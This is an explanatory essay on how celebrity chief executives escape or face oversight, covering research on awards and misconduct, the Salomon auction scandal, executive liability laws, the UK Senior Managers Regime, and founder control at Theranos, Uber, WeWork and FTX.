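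### Reputation as a restraint, and as a licence

Famous executives may report honestly to protect their reputation, or manipulate the figures to keep up appearances. *Value or Glamour* (Koh, 2011) examines celebrity executives' reporting and performance.

HKUST Business School's *CEO reputation and earnings quality* (2010) describes evidence for the more favourable view. Researchers used about 2,000 yearly observations of large American companies from 1992 to 2001, and measured a chief executive's reputation by coverage in the business press. Companies whose reported earnings were unreliable were more likely to hire a well-regarded chief executive, and there was some evidence that their earnings became more reliable afterwards. Companies with famous executives can therefore have unreliable accounts that predate those executives. This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between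 famous and obscure executives, but it does not refute Malmendier and Tate's result on earnings management, which compares the same executives before and after an award.

A 2022 study by Li and colleagues found that award-winning chief executives of Chinese listed companies were more likely to commit financial misconduct after the award than before it. The effect was stronger among executives who were underpaid and in industries where awards were rare. The researchers attribute it to winners coming to feel entitled to break rules. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026), which cites the study, also lists other consequences of awards found in earlier research, including more risk-taking and more innovation.

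On that account, the award changes the leader, and the board may not have relaxed its oversight. Official records of misconduct also depend on who gets caught. If regulators and journalists watch famous people more closely, recorded misconduct could rise after an award because oversight became stronger.

Awards to a subordinate can help check the chief executive's power. Wu (2017), in *Managing Earnings for My Boss*, studied national awards for chief financial officers, who prepare the accounts but usually answer to the chief executive. Winners gained better career prospects and higher pay than matched non-winners, and the chief executive's power over them fell substantially. Wu also found that this shift in bargaining power mattered for earnings management. A finance chief who can easily find another job is harder to pressure. The effect of public esteem on oversight therefore depends partly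 on who holds it, and a company with several respected executives may be safer than one with only one.

Celebrity may also limit how chief executives can behave. Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2018), in *The Shackles of CEO Celebrity*, argue that the press makes executives famous by casting them as creators, transformers, rebels or saviours, and that audiences then expect them to keep playing the role. Timothy Pollock, a co-author, said that celebrity chief executives "get penalized" for stepping out of character, according to the Academy of Management's *Risks and rewards of CEOs getting typecast*.

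ASU Now's *CEO fame is not always good news, ASU research finds* (2018) presents this as a theory rather than a finding. If it is right, celebrity executives have less freedom than they seem to, but this does not mean that anyone is overseeing them. Public expectations would push a rebel towards more rebellion whether or not the company needed it. A board that wanted the rebel to follow rules would have to overcome the public's wishes as well as the executive's. Solomon and Bendickson, also theorizing, suggest that celebrity executives tend to stick with a failing strategy rather than admit that it needs changing.

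### How boards treat famous and obscure executives

Most of these researchers measured companies' share returns, profits, acquisitions and accounts, and inferred from them, with varying caution, what had happened in the boardroom. The inference is shaky because a fall in returns after a chief executive wins an award has several possible causes. The chief executive may have been distracted by writing a memoir, despite complaints from an attentive board, or the directors may have stopped asking questions. The share price would look the same in either case.

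Dismissals are better evidence, because the directors themselves decide them. *Why do some CEOs become celebrities while others don't* (Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues, 2021) lists protection from dismissal, higher pay and more seats on other boards among the personal benefits of celebrity.

Boards also appear to use awards when judging executives who did not win them. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory* followed 857 American companies from 2006 to 2015 and found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive without an award when competitors' chief executives had won one. Disappointing earnings strengthened the effect, and similarity between the directors and the chief executive weakened it. *How Boards Use Competitor CEO Awards to Interpret Firm Performance* (2026) proposes that this happens because rivals' awards change how much weight directors give to their own company's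 results. If a magazine's choice of winners can lead a board to dismiss an executive who was not chosen, directors are relying partly on outsiders' judgment, much as Khurana's search committees did. They would then be slower to doubt an executive whom the same outsiders admire.

But prominence can count against an executive when a company performs badly. In *The Price of Prominence*, Hennig and colleagues studied more than 4,000 chief executives of American companies and also asked people to judge invented cases. They found that more extraverted chief executives may be more likely to be dismissed when performance declines. The study concerned extraversion rather than fame, but its explanation involves prominence, since boards may hold a visible and forceful leader more responsible for results. This fits the pay cuts that Wade and colleagues found for past medallists at loss-making companies,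 and Hamdani and Kastiel's argument that a star's power disappears once the market loses faith.

Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports research suggesting that others may see a forced departure as a sign that the directors failed to monitor the chief executive. That can damage the directors' reputations, which gives them a reason to delay a dismissal whether the chief executive is famous or not. A low rate of dismissal therefore doesn't prove that directors are in awe of a chief executive.

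The decisions that researchers can observe, on pay and dismissal, therefore suggest that boards are generous to famous executives while results are good and may treat them harshly when results are bad. Poor results are also the easiest problem for a board to notice. These data would not show when directors failed to ask about the conduct of a famous executive whose company was profitable, or about a danger that had not yet harmed the company.

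## Laws and cases that held named executives to account

A well-known leader can also make a company easier to oversee. If one identifiable person must answer for a company's actions, regulators know whom to question, and that person has a reason to find out what the company is doing. Events at the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers in 1991 showed both the danger of leaving responsibility vague and the usefulness of a famous name.

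### Salomon's false bids

Salomon was a primary dealer, one of the firms the US government had designated to trade its debt. The Treasury barred bidders from seeking more than 35% of an issue at any one yield, to stop any firm from cornering the market. On 21 February 1991 it auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, bid for the full 35% in Salomon's name and for another 35% in the name of each of two customers, without their knowledge. According to the SEC's 1992 settlement order, *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss*, Salomon ended up with 56.7% of the notes.

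Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed that same day that two bids seemed to come from related companies, according to a Treasury chronology held by the SEC Historical Society (1991). In April the Treasury wrote to one of the customers about this and sent Mozer a copy. He then admitted one false bid to his superior, John Meriwether. Within a week the chief executive, John Gutfreund, the president, Thomas Strauss, and the chief legal officer, Donald Feuerstein, also knew. Feuerstein told the others that the bid was a criminal act and that they should report it. They agreed that Gutfreund or Strauss would tell the New York Fed, but neither did for more than three months.

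No one investigated Mozer either. Meriwether told the SEC that he thought his duty had ended when he informed his superiors. Strauss expected Meriwether and Feuerstein to act, Feuerstein expected instructions from the government, and Gutfreund assumed that the others would do what was needed. Mozer submitted another false bid the day after he confessed and one more in May. In June Gutfreund met Treasury officials to discuss the May auction but did not mention the February bid.

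The directors heard about all this only on 8 August, after outside lawyers had found more false bids. One director was Warren Buffett, the celebrated investor who ran Berkshire Hathaway. He had joined the board in 1987, when Berkshire bought a 12% stake for $700 million. His reputation had not protected Salomon, because management kept the board ignorant. *Warren Buffett's wild ride at Salomon* (Loomis, 1997) adds that Gutfreund did not show the directors a letter in which the New York Fed questioned its future relationship with the firm. The Fed had expected the directors to replace management after reading it, and took their inaction for defiance.

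### What Buffett's reputation did

By mid-August lenders were deserting Salomon, which had only $4 billion of equity supporting $150 billion of assets. On the morning of Sunday 18 August the Treasury banned Salomon from its auctions. Gutfreund and Strauss resigned that day, and the board made Buffett interim chairman. Buffett repeatedly told the Treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, that the ban could bankrupt the firm and damage the world's financial system. Buffett planned to refuse the job if Salomon went bankrupt. About four hours later the Treasury let Salomon bid for its own account again, but not for customers.

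On one reading, Buffett was a trusted man who talked a regulator out of a penalty. Brady had long been friendly with him, and officials had to consider what would happen if Buffett left. But his reputation did not persuade everyone. The New York Fed's president, Gerald Corrigan, warned him against seeking help from friends in Washington, and the SEC's chairman refused to help. In a sympathetic account, Loomis, a friend of Buffett and a Berkshire shareholder, suggests that Corrigan changed his mind because he took the talk of bankruptcy and Buffett's departure seriously. In *The Salomon Brothers Treasury Auction Scandal*, Macfarlane, Salomon's treasurer at the time, instead credits Buffett's pledge that outside lawyers would investigate the firm and report to the Treasury. If so, Buffett's reputation made the pledge believable, and the pledge gave officials more information.

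Salomon waived attorney-client privilege, which would have let it keep its lawyers' advice secret, and produced documents and witnesses. In September, Buffett gave Congress a report showing that Salomon and a few customers had controlled 94% of the notes open to competitive bids in the May auction. The firm had previously admitted only to buying 44% for itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salomon Cornered Market* (1991). In his opening statement, reproduced in Talkative Man's *Warren Buffett's Opening Statement at Salomon Brothers Testimony*, Buffett welcomed the authorities' use of their powers to subpoena witnesses and prosecute them for perjury, which he noted Salomon's own investigators lacked.

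In May 1992 Salomon agreed to pay $290 million, with $190 million in fines and forfeitures and $100 million to compensate victims. The Department of Justice brought no criminal charges against the firm, citing its cooperation and its change of management. Salomon also accepted a 60-day suspension as a primary dealer, and could not bid for customers again until August, almost a year after the ban began (American Banker, *Solomon accepts $290 million fine, 60-day suspension as primary dealer*). In December Gutfreund agreed to pay $100,000 and never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss and Meriwether accepted smaller fines and suspensions of six and three months. None of the three admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Mozer, who pleaded guilty to lying to the Fed, spent nearly four months in prison.

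There were also signs of deference to Buffett. Members of the congressional committee had "nothing but praise" for his reforms, according to Time's *Salomon's Minefields*. To replace Feuerstein, Buffett chose Robert Denham, a lawyer he had worked with for 17 years. Buffett called Denham his "first and only choice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buffett Chooses L.A. Attorney as Salomon Counsel*. Denham later succeeded Buffett as chairman. This arrangement would have been worrying if Buffett had had something to hide.

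Buffett's reputation seems to have helped the outside checks more than it replaced them. Investigators could test what he told them, and the threat of prosecution remained until the settlement. He was also unusually free to be candid because he had not managed the firm during the offences. A famous leader whose own conduct was under investigation would have had much more to lose by cooperating.

### Trust in a person and accountability of a person

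Trusting a leader means expecting them to behave well. Whatever people expect, a leader is accountable if they personally have a specific duty, and a body they do not control can find out whether they met it and penalise them if they did not. A chief executive who takes "full responsibility" in an interview risks only some damage to their reputation if nobody can dismiss, fine or prosecute them.

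An executive can be both trusted and accountable, as Buffett was, or only one of the two. Gutfreund's colleagues trusted him in the spring of 1991, and nobody outside the firm knew there was anything to hold him to account for. The law can also make an obscure finance director accountable even if nobody admires that person. The SEC concluded from the Salomon case that when several supervisors learn of misconduct, they must decide who will do what. Several laws go further and assign responsibilities in advance.

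### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law can make senior managers criminally liable for a company's violation even if they did not take part in it or know about it. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs and had shipped adulterated and misbranded products. A jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that managers can at least find out about the products they sell, whereas the public is helpless.

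The Court explained the duty more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses in 1970 and in another in 1971, and wrote to Park about the second. When they returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and he had not done so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

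This is much stricter than the Caremark duty, under which liability requires bad faith. It also does not depend on the board, because directors who think their chief executive is irreplaceable cannot stop the government from prosecuting.

Park's fine was only $250, but later sentences have been heavier. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business that caused a large salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each. They had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and prosecutors did not claim the men knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

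It is hard to measure whether the doctrine makes food and drugs safer. Prosecutors use it rarely and choose their cases, so researchers have no good way to compare executives who face the risk with similar ones who do not. The evidence consists largely of individual prosecutions, which show that executives do get punished but not how many violations the threat of punishment prevents.

The moral objection is that personal liability can be unfair. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on whether his company was guilty, and a prosecutor under public pressure might prefer one recognisable defendant to a long inquiry into how an organisation failed. The defence of powerlessness protects officers who could not have prevented the offence, but not those who made reasonable efforts that a jury later thinks inadequate.

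### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company each to sign a certificate for every quarterly and annual report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving management. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate under the act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

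Jensen Huang at Nvidia, like the head of any other listed American company, has to sign a statement about the company's accounts. This law does not require anyone to sign a comparable statement about whether an AI model is safe to release.

Early studies tested whether investors reacted when executives certified their companies' accounts. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to do so under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no noticeable effect on share prices. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only 42 banking groups and found that share prices rose, with larger gains at the more opaque groups. Certification may therefore matter most when outsiders have difficulty judging a company's finances.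 But investors may also have already believed the accounts were honest, in which case certification might have deterred future fraud without affecting share prices.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell. After that, companies did more real earnings management, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, which is harder to punish because the resulting accounts are accurate. The fall can't be credited to the required signatures alone, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed the rules for auditors and internal controls, and the scandals at Enron and other companies had frightened executives.

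Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. In 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. He argued that subordinates had deceived him. Because the crime requires knowledge, prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, which they did not have to do in Park's case. Companies have responded by making lower-level managers sign their own certificates. This may bring problems to the chief executive's attention, or it may only produce documents that the chief executive can use as a defence.

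### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain's approach began with a complaint similar to the SEC's about Salomon. In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It argued that responsibility must rest with specific individuals for anyone to be held accountable.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires firms to decide in advance who is responsible for what. It began with banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. The most senior people, including the chief executive and the chairs of the board and its main committees, need approval from one or both of the financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a map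 shows how these fit together. Firms must assign some duties, such as responsibility for whistleblowing arrangements, to a named person. If part of the business breaks the rules, the regulator can ask whether the person responsible for it took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A related Certification Regime requires firms to check each year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

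In 2018, regulators used the regime to fine Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Barclays' board cut his bonus but kept him. The regulators therefore personally penalised a leader whose own directors wanted him to stay.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of the regulator's own supervisors and of 140 banks and insurers. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

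These numbers are impressive, but firms had an incentive to give favourable answers to the body that supervises them, and the PRA itself urged caution for that reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered under 10% of regulated firms, but firms in a larger survey would have had the same incentive. Somewhat better evidence comes from the Banking Standards Board, which asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, but the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

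The PRA's records of what firms did are less encouraging. In about four and a half years, firms reported disciplining senior managers for breaking the conduct rules in only 16 cases, across about 7,850 senior management posts. Firms did cut individuals' pay after nearly 400 damaging events between 2014 and 2018, but the data did not show that the new regime had increased these cuts. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, and some of those may effectively have been refusals.

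### Few penalties, many records

The FCA has penalised few people under the regime. From March 2016 to September 2020 it opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). From 2022 to October 2024 it took action in two senior managers' cases and closed 28 without action, according to figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024).

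A low number of penalties could mean that the regime prevents misconduct or that regulators fail to punish it. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports that senior people interviewed in the industry were divided on this. Investigations can deter people even when they end without action, because they take so long. Those the FCA closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average (Mondaq, 2025). But a regime that relies on delay punishes the innocent as much as the guilty. It is also a poor check on a powerful chief executive, who may have a company's lawyers and a loyal board to help them withstand a long investigation.

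Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees also said that fear of liability led to more careful decisions and clearer records of who had made them. Others complained that it made managers "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. Both groups could be describing the same records. A record helps oversight if it shows what a manager knew and which options they rejected, but it helps little if its author wrote it mainly to look reasonable afterwards.

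When the regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described bankers avoiding senior posts or playing down their own importance to escape responsibility. This reluctance seems to have faded, since most firms told the PRA they could still recruit the people they needed, and Hickman and Brener found little sign of candidates demanding extra pay for the risk.

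Naming people in advance can also make one of them a scapegoat. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the work, and his written responsibilities made him easy to identify. But a project of that size depends on decisions by the executive team and board. The commission worried that nobody is held to account when responsibility is shared, but penalizing one executive can also let the others avoid blame. The PRA says individual duties add to the board's collective duties and do not replace them. Most of the firms it surveyed agreed, though a few reported some tension between the two.

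### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government and both regulators proposed to simplify the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. The regulators published their first changes in April 2026. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes that include those to criminal record checks, references, responsibility maps and temporary appointments. Most took effect that month. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *SMCR+ View* (2026), dismissed the changes as "tweaks".

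Changes to the legislation could go further. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would take the Certification Regime out of statute and leave the regulators to design a replacement. It would also repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and the statutory duty to report breaches of the conduct rules, though regulators could keep similar requirements in their rulebooks. For some senior posts, a firm would have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval.

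Most of the 58 responses, many of them from the industry, favoured the main proposals. A minority warned that without prior approval, standards would vary between firms and internal pressure could lead to unsuitable appointments. Prior approval matters for star executives because a regulator can refuse a candidate most easily before investors and staff depend on that person. Many respondents wanted to keep it for the most senior or critical posts. If the regulators do so, the checks on chief executives may change little, and their effect will depend largely on whether the regulators are willing to refuse a candidate or impose a penalty.

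## Famous founders and their boards: Theranos, Uber, WeWork and FTX

No regulator has to approve the chief executive of a young technology company. Only its investors and directors can refuse or remove a founder, and from about 2010 many of them gave up much of that power to founders they were eager to fund. The founders of Theranos, Uber, WeWork and FTX all lost control, but at different speeds and for different reasons, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of a founder's reputation from those of voting power.

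### How founders kept control

Venture capital firms buy shares in private start-ups. They usually negotiate board seats and contractual rights that can let them force a founder out, but their returns depend on very few successes. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, cite a sample of more than 22,000 start-ups in which 75% ended up with no value and only 0.39% reached a sale or listing worth at least $500 million. If an investor loses a great success to a rival, the missed gain may be many times larger than the money it would lose by backing a failure. When several firms compete to fund the same founder, the founder can choose the one that asks for the least control.

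Dual-class shares give founders more lasting protection. Companies often adopt them when they first sell shares to the public, as Google and Facebook did. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) reports that companies with such shares made up 15% of American stock market debuts in 2020 but raised 60% of the money.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 10 million with ten votes each, and outside investors own 90 million with one vote each. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the company. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each carrying *k* votes, has this share of the vote:

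*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

If everyone else's shares carry one vote each, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each has a majority when they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. That takes just over 9% of the company with ten votes a share, and about 1% with 100.

The gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the company is called the wedge. It tends to widen after a listing because founders sell mainly their low-vote shares. Suppose the founder in the example had also owned 20 million of the one-vote shares. That founder would have had 30% of the company and 63% of the votes. Selling those shares would leave the founder with 10% of the company and 52.6% of the votes. The founder would then bear ten cents of every dollar the company lost, instead of thirty, and could still outvote everyone else.

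### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, after leaving college in her second year. She claimed that its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The company raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018) against its president, Ramesh Balwani. Theranos's laboratory used its own device for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered, and ran most of the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which its staff had modified.

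Theranos's board was unusually eminent for a start-up. In 2014 it included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, along with a former defence secretary, two former senators, a retired admiral and a retired Marine general. Fortune (2014) reported that nearly all the other outside directors had come to the company through Shultz. One of the senators had been a heart-transplant surgeon, but few directors had any background in medicine. MedCity News reported that the directors were not equipped to understand the science and that management did not try to teach them.

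The Theranos directors also had little formal power over Holmes. A 2013 letter described by MedCity News proposed letting her exchange her one-vote shares for shares with 100 votes each. The directors could still question her, press for an outside inquiry or resign in protest, but if they dismissed her, she could use her votes to replace them.

Holmes and Balwani also controlled what the directors heard. The SEC said the company had no other senior managers from 2009 to 2016, and that Holmes generally handled dealings with the board. Balwani told laboratory staff to use code names for the outside machines so that other employees would not know about them.

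Theranos's directors received warnings. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked at the company, told him that something was wrong. According to Tyler, Shultz replied that Holmes had assured him the company went beyond all regulatory standards (Michigan Public, 2022). In October 2015, the Wall Street Journal began reporting that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Shultz later testified that he had assumed Holmes's claims were true: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me" (Bloomberg, 2017). Gary Roughead, a retired admiral on the board, learned from the press how widely Theranos used outside machines, and even then did not ask Holmes whether her technology worked.

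Her votes cannot explain this, because a director who cannot dismiss a chief executive can still question her. An early director, Avie Tevanian, did so. He told Good Morning America that Holmes started to ignore him and eventually had another board member ask him to resign, which he did, years before the 2013 letter. The retired general, James Mattis, proposed comparing Theranos devices with approved ones aboard Navy ships, which might have exposed the problem, but the comparison never took place. Mattis also had money at stake, having invested $85,000 and received about $150,000 from the company for serving on the board, according to Good Morning America.

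People outside the boardroom eventually stopped Holmes. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker, complained to federal regulators, who found multiple failures to meet standards, and the company had to close its laboratories. The directors did much less. In October 2015 Theranos moved Shultz and Kissinger to an advisory board, and Holmes said the new structure "codifies" how the company had worked for years, according to Kokalitcheva (2015). Axios (2017) reported that the company had still not commissioned an outside inquiry as of March 2017.

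Holmes gave up her voting control only in March 2018, in a settlement with the SEC. She also agreed to pay $500,000 and return 18.9 million shares, without admitting or denying the allegations. She remained chief executive until June, when prosecutors announced criminal charges. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Faheid (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* that she could leave prison for a halfway house in August 2027.

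### Uber

Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, had less voting power than Holmes. Uber had shares with extra votes, but its early investors also held many of them. Kalanick owned about 10% of the company and therefore had only about 16% of the votes. In the earlier example, a founder with the same stake had a majority.

Kalanick's investors nonetheless gave him more power while Uber was growing. In 2016 they agreed to add three seats to the eight-member board and let him alone fill them. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had agreed to the change, later sued him, alleging that he had hidden serious misconduct at the company when he asked for the seats. Kalanick denied the claims, and Benchmark later dropped the suit.

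In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who had failed to act on her complaints. The board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate, and in June it adopted all his recommendations. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, went on leave but kept his job. A week later Benchmark and four other investors demanded his resignation. Together they had about 40% of the votes, too few to remove him, but he resigned that day. He kept his board seat, and in September he used his special right to appoint two new directors without consulting the rest of the board. The next month the board agreed to give every share one vote.

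Hamdani and Kastiel use Uber to argue that even sophisticated investors can fail to contain a founder they consider uniquely valuable. Uber's investors acted when scandal began to threaten the company's value, which fits this argument but fits a simpler explanation equally well. Uber was growing very fast, and investors may tolerate a lot from the head of any such company, even one they don't admire. If Benchmark was right about the concealment, the investors also lacked information they needed to act earlier.

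### WeWork

Investors in the office-rental company WeWork knew more. In August 2019 its parent company published the filing required for a stock market listing, which showed that shares held by the co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, would carry 20 votes each, giving him a majority of votes. The company rented space in buildings he partly owned, had lent him money, and had agreed to pay a business he controlled $5.9 million for rights to the word "We". If Neumann died, his wife would help choose his successor. The company had lost more than $1.6 billion in 2018 on revenue of about $1.8 billion.

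The directors, several of whom represented investors, can't have been surprised by much of this. They had allowed the company to do business with Neumann personally, and in January 2019 the Japanese group SoftBank had invested at a valuation of $47 billion. Hamdani and Kastiel attribute this tolerance to investors' belief in the founder. Investors also had a financial reason to be patient, since a successful listing would let them sell their shares at a profit, and a public quarrel with Neumann could have spoiled the listing.

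Public-market investors did not share their confidence. Within weeks, advisers were discussing a valuation below $20 billion. The company needed the money from the listing and a $6 billion loan that banks had promised if the listing succeeded. Under pressure from SoftBank and other directors, Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September and agreed to cut his votes to three per share. His remaining votes still gave him bargaining power, and in October SoftBank offered him terms worth up to $1.7 billion as part of a rescue that gave it control, though it later withdrew part of the offer.

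The WeWork case is unusually informative because Neumann, his votes and his business were the same in July and September. By September, however, new investors with no prior commitment to him had read the terms. Required disclosure thus provided a check on Neumann that the board had not, partly because WeWork urgently needed those investors' money.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled the cryptocurrency exchange FTX through majority ownership rather than special shares. John Ray, a restructuring specialist, replaced him as chief executive in November 2022 and described the company to a court six days later. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) stated that Bankman-Fried owned about 75% of the main exchange's parent company, 53% of the American exchange's parent and 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm. Ray knew of no investor apart from the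 co-founders who owned more than 2% of any part of the group. An investor with 2% who investigated Bankman-Fried would have paid the whole cost but received only 2% of the benefit to shareholders.

Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and even diligent directors would have had few records to check. Ray found no accounting department and no accurate list of bank accounts. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messages that deleted automatically, and encouraged employees to do the same. Auditors had approved the 2021 accounts of two parts of the group, but Ray advised the court not to rely on those accounts.

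These gaps made it easier to hide how FTX treated Alameda. An exchange normally closes a customer's position automatically when losses become too large for the collateral. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from parts of this system and used software to conceal its misuse of customers' funds. Alameda had also lent Bankman-Fried $1 billion. Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the shortfall.

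A cash crisis forced Bankman-Fried out within days, after customers rushed to withdraw their money. Senior colleagues negotiated with him through the night. He consulted several lawyers and his father, then agreed to resign at about 4.30 a.m. on 11 November. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the June 2026 appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

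Before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried testified before Congress. The appeals court found that he had publicly reassured regulators that customers' money was safe while spending some of it on political contributions. This shows that he sought influence in Washington and was listened to there, but not that any lawmaker or regulator held back because of him. FTX's main exchange was based abroad and closed to American users, which also limited what American agencies could see. Ray blamed faulty regulatory oversight abroad, among other things.

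LedgerX, an American derivatives business in the FTX group, held licences from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang controlled access to the digital assets of the group's main businesses, but not to those of LedgerX, which Ray believed was solvent. Bankman-Fried was just as famous at LedgerX as elsewhere in the group, so regulation probably made some of the difference. But LedgerX was also a different kind of business, and Ray had been in charge for less than a week when he made that assessment.

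### What happens when investors replace a founder

These four companies became famous because their founders fell, so they cannot show how often a powerful founder harms a company. Ewens and Marx studied 11,929 American companies that were founded between 1995 and 2008 and raised venture capital. About 15% of these companies replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed on in another role.

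In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or achieve a good sale. But investors may replace founders because a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affected how easily investors could replace a founder but didn't depend on the company's condition. These agreements restrict employees from leaving to join a competitor. When a state enforces them more strictly, investors have more trouble recruiting an experienced executive, so they replace fewer founders.

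Ewens and Marx found the opposite when they used only the differences in founder replacement that these laws caused. Replacing a founder made a company more likely to go public or be sold on attractive terms. The effect was larger for founders in top posts and seemed larger when the founder left completely. This suggests that investors who fear losing a founder may often overestimate the danger.

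The method assumes that non-compete laws affect start-ups' success only through founder replacement, which is debatable because looser laws also help a start-up hire engineers. The result also concerns founders whom investors were able to replace, and Uber, WeWork and FTX are all younger than any company in the sample. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) describes research linking replacement to investors with long experience, good reputations and close industry relationships. Such an investor may be able to recruit a better successor and has less reason to worry about offending one founder.

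Evidence from Denmark is more mixed. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, examined 4,172 start-ups. Those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. Chen suggests that this is because replacement is most common at the worst and the best companies. A weak founder leaves a company that may be beyond saving, while a very successful company outgrows a capable founder.

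Founders can also matter as much as their admirers think. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, which no board had chosen or timed. Growth and profits suffered for years afterwards, and sales at larger start-ups were reduced by about 60% on average. They attribute this mainly to the entrepreneurs' special qualities rather than to the disruption of changing leaders. A board's fear of losing its founder may therefore be reasonable. The two findings are compatible because death removes good and bad founders alike, whereas investors can replace those they think unsuitable and look for a successor first.

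### How founder control ages

Cremers and colleagues compared American companies that had dual-class shares with similar companies that had one class, using data from 1980 to 2019. They measured valuation by Tobin's *Q*, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Their reasoning takes the form of an equation:

*Q*(dual) = *Q*(single) + Δ*Q*(vision) + Δ*Q*(agency).

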